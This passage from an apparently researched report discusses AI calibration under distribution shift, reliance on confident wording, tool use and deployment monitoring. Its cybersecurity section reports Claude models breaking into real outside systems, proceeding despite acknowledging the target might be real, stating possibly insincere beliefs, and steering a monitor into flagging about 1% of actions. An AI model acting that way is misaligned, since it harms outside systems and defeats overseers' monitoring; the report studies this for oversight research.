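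They then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of three languages and tested them in that language and in English. Participants saw hard geography questions with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer themselves. The last column of the table is the product of the two rates before it.

| Language | GPT-4o's strongly worded answers that were wrong | Reliance on strong wording | Wrong and relied on |
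|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese, where 59% of its phrases were hedges. But the Japanese speakers also relied more on every kind of phrase, including hedges, in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging protected them less than it might seem to.

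The last column is only a rough estimate of harm because it combines errors on exam questions with reliance on geography questions, and assumes that people rely on right and wrong answers equally often. Participants never saw the answers, so they couldn't judge them. Relying on GPT-4o's strongly worded answers could also be sensible, since about 85% of them were right. Relying on the smaller Llama model's would be much worse, since 38% of its strongly worded answers were wrong in English and 77% in German.

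People relied even more on answers with no expression of confidence than on strongly worded ones, so removing confidence statements would probably not make them more careful. Matching the wording to the model's confidence might work better. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that people's confidence in a model's answers was less well calibrated than the model's own, and that matching the wording narrowed the gap. But if the model is overconfident on a new subject, matching the wording would pass that overconfidence on to the user.

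### Repairing calibration with a small sample

The language experiments showed that a developer can often set a reliable threshold in a new domain by labeling just a few hundred answers. Where such labeling is possible, the argument is mainly a reason to do it before relying on the model.

However, labels, the correct answers needed to check a deployed system, are often late, costly or unavailable. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, lists this among the barriers to monitoring. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers.

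Unlabelled questions can't fully replace labelled ones. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) proves that no method of estimating accuracy from unlabelled questions works for every kind of shift. In the earlier fact-checking example, a claim's chance of being false fell from 80% to 31% when false claims became rarer. The model's only clue might have been sensational wording, found in 80% of false claims and 20% of true ones.

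If false claims fell from half of the total to a tenth, the share of claims with sensational wording would fall from 50% to 26%. The share could also fall to 26% because the new source uses such wording less often, in which case each sensational claim could still be 80% likely to be false. The unlabelled text could be the same in both cases, so the developer would have to assume one explanation or check whether some of the claims are true.

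### Broad training and tools

There is some truth in the objection that a model trained on much of the web will rarely meet anything new, and earlier sections described corrections that worked well on new sets of questions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that a difference in the data does not by itself establish failure, but points out that concept shift can occur even when the questions look familiar.

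Search can supply facts that a model lacks, but it can also make the model more confident in the answers it still gets wrong. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model in three settings: without tools, with a prompt to use them, and after reinforcement learning to use them. The table gives the model's average stated confidence on questions that it got wrong in all three settings.

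| Questions and tool | No tool | Prompted to use tool | Trained to use tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ, search | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA, search | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2025, running code | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500, running code | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search raised models' confidence in wrong answers, while running code lowered it. Xuan and colleagues think this is because search results are noisy, whereas code gives definite feedback. Some of the increase with search may come from the extra training, because prompting alone added only 2 to 5 points. Search also raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1% after training, so it supplied missing knowledge. When the researchers rewarded calibration as well as accuracy, expected calibration error fell by up to 68% in relative terms, and the improvement carried over to new questions and to noisier web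 search.

A correction fitted to a model's confidence before it searches may not work afterward. Chhikara (2026), in *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay*, fitted a recalibration map to three models' confidence before they retrieved any documents. The map improved calibration after one or two retrievals, but after three, the recalibrated confidence was less well calibrated than the raw confidence for every model. Whether search helps also depends on the subject. In *TimeSeek* (2026), it improved forecasts about the economy and sport, but often made no difference to forecasts about politics and about science and technology, or made them worse.

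### Comparison with human experts

Human experts are miscalibrated too, so miscalibration alone is not a fair reason to reject a model. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* found that models' confidence judgements were about as accurate as people's and that both tended to be overconfident. However, the models did not consistently update their judgements from experience.

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* reports that both experts and models were more often right when they were more confident. It calls both "calibrated", but the result mainly concerns discrimination (how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones), so either group could still be overconfident.

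### When nobody can label the new cases

Without labels, developers can't repair calibration with a small sample. Broad training may still help, but nobody can confirm that it has helped enough.

Tools help if they can check an answer. A computer can verify a formal proof or test a program that no person could have written, so some answers can be checked even when the question is beyond human expertise. Search is less useful for these questions because it can't find an answer that nobody has published.

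The comparison with experts also doesn't help when a question is too hard for them, because their errors on easier questions are no evidence that the model is right about the harder one.

Testers could measure calibration on the hardest questions they can check and extrapolate to questions they can't. The hard-easy effect suggests that overconfidence would grow as questions get harder, although it grew much less for reasoning models in LifeEval. Extrapolation also assumes that the trend continues past the hardest checkable questions, which testers can't verify.

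### Evidence from medicine and cybersecurity

The Indian legal test described earlier used chatbots already on the market, and one of them was highly confident in every wrong verdict. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* found a similar problem in a test of medical explanations for patients. The models presented 88% of their most serious errors with high confidence, and the rate ranged from 62% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 100% for Grok. Their confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (at most 0.124). This test used older models and did not measure how patients would react.

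Four incidents that Anthropic assessed in September 2026 are more direct evidence of a model misjudging an unfamiliar situation. In these incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from that run, without the surrounding context. The copies judged that 79% of it probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. The gap was smaller for an internal research model, which judged 66% of the evidence to be real out of context and 31% during its own run.

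Anthropic also replayed part of the Mythos 5 run and asked the model for the probability that its target was real. It answered 5%. When asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less, although it had received no new evidence about the target.

A single wrong estimate of 5% does not establish miscalibration, because events with a 5% chance sometimes happen. Mythos 5 failed more clearly at discrimination, because it discounted evidence that it could interpret correctly in isolation.

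Distribution shift may have contributed. Anthropic notes that many of its training environments are simulations, which may bias models towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are uncertain. That assumption would usually be right in training and wrong on the open internet. However, Anthropic did not find a single root cause.

Miscalibration also can't explain all of the behaviour. When Anthropic added evidence at one point in the run that the target was real, the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead about 45% of the time, the same as before. The model also admitted possible harm more often when told that its answer was private (27%, compared with 13%), so its stated beliefs may not have been entirely sincere. Better calibration might have made the model doubt that it was in a simulation,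 but doubt alone would often not have stopped it.

### Monitoring confidence after deployment

The most direct proposal is to keep checking a sample of answers after release. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that people review ordinary cases as well as flagged ones, because two automated checks can make the same mistake and flag nothing. It also recommends repeating calibration whenever the domain, the response format or the model changes. The surrounding software needs checking too. In one tool, a compatibility fault gave every label imported from older files a confidence of 100%.

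Testing repeatedly for a change in calibration makes false alarms more likely. If a team tests every day at the 5% significance level, and the tests are independent, it has a 79% chance of at least one false alarm within 30 days even if calibration has not changed.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents a monitor for detecting changes in calibration. It records where each outcome falls within the model's predicted distribution, then ranks that position among the earlier ones. If calibration is stable, every rank is equally likely. The monitor predicts that some ranks will be more common than others, and its running score grows when those predictions succeed. With stable calibration, the score has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the monitor runs.

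The monitor needs the actual outcomes. It detects only changes, so it would not flag a model that had been equally overconfident from the start. Farran tested it on synthetic data, not on a language model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes similar change detection for language models and notes that the change may come from the search system, the tools or the refusal policy, as well as from users' questions.

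If outcomes aren't available, a monitor can look for disagreement between models. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) train a classifier with many plausible versions of its last layer. They measure how much these versions disagree with the main prediction on familiar data, and raise an alarm if they disagree unusually often on new data. They test this on hospital records, among other data, and prove that it detects harmful shifts under certain assumptions.

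But disagreement depends only on the inputs, so the monitor will detect nothing if the correct answers change while the inputs stay the same. It may also miss errors on which all the versions agree, much like the confidently repeated errors described earlier. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) identifies a similar weakness in monitors that use the model's own confidence, and says they need periodic checks against real labels.

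A model's writing can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The monitor flagged about 50% when that reasoning was removed.
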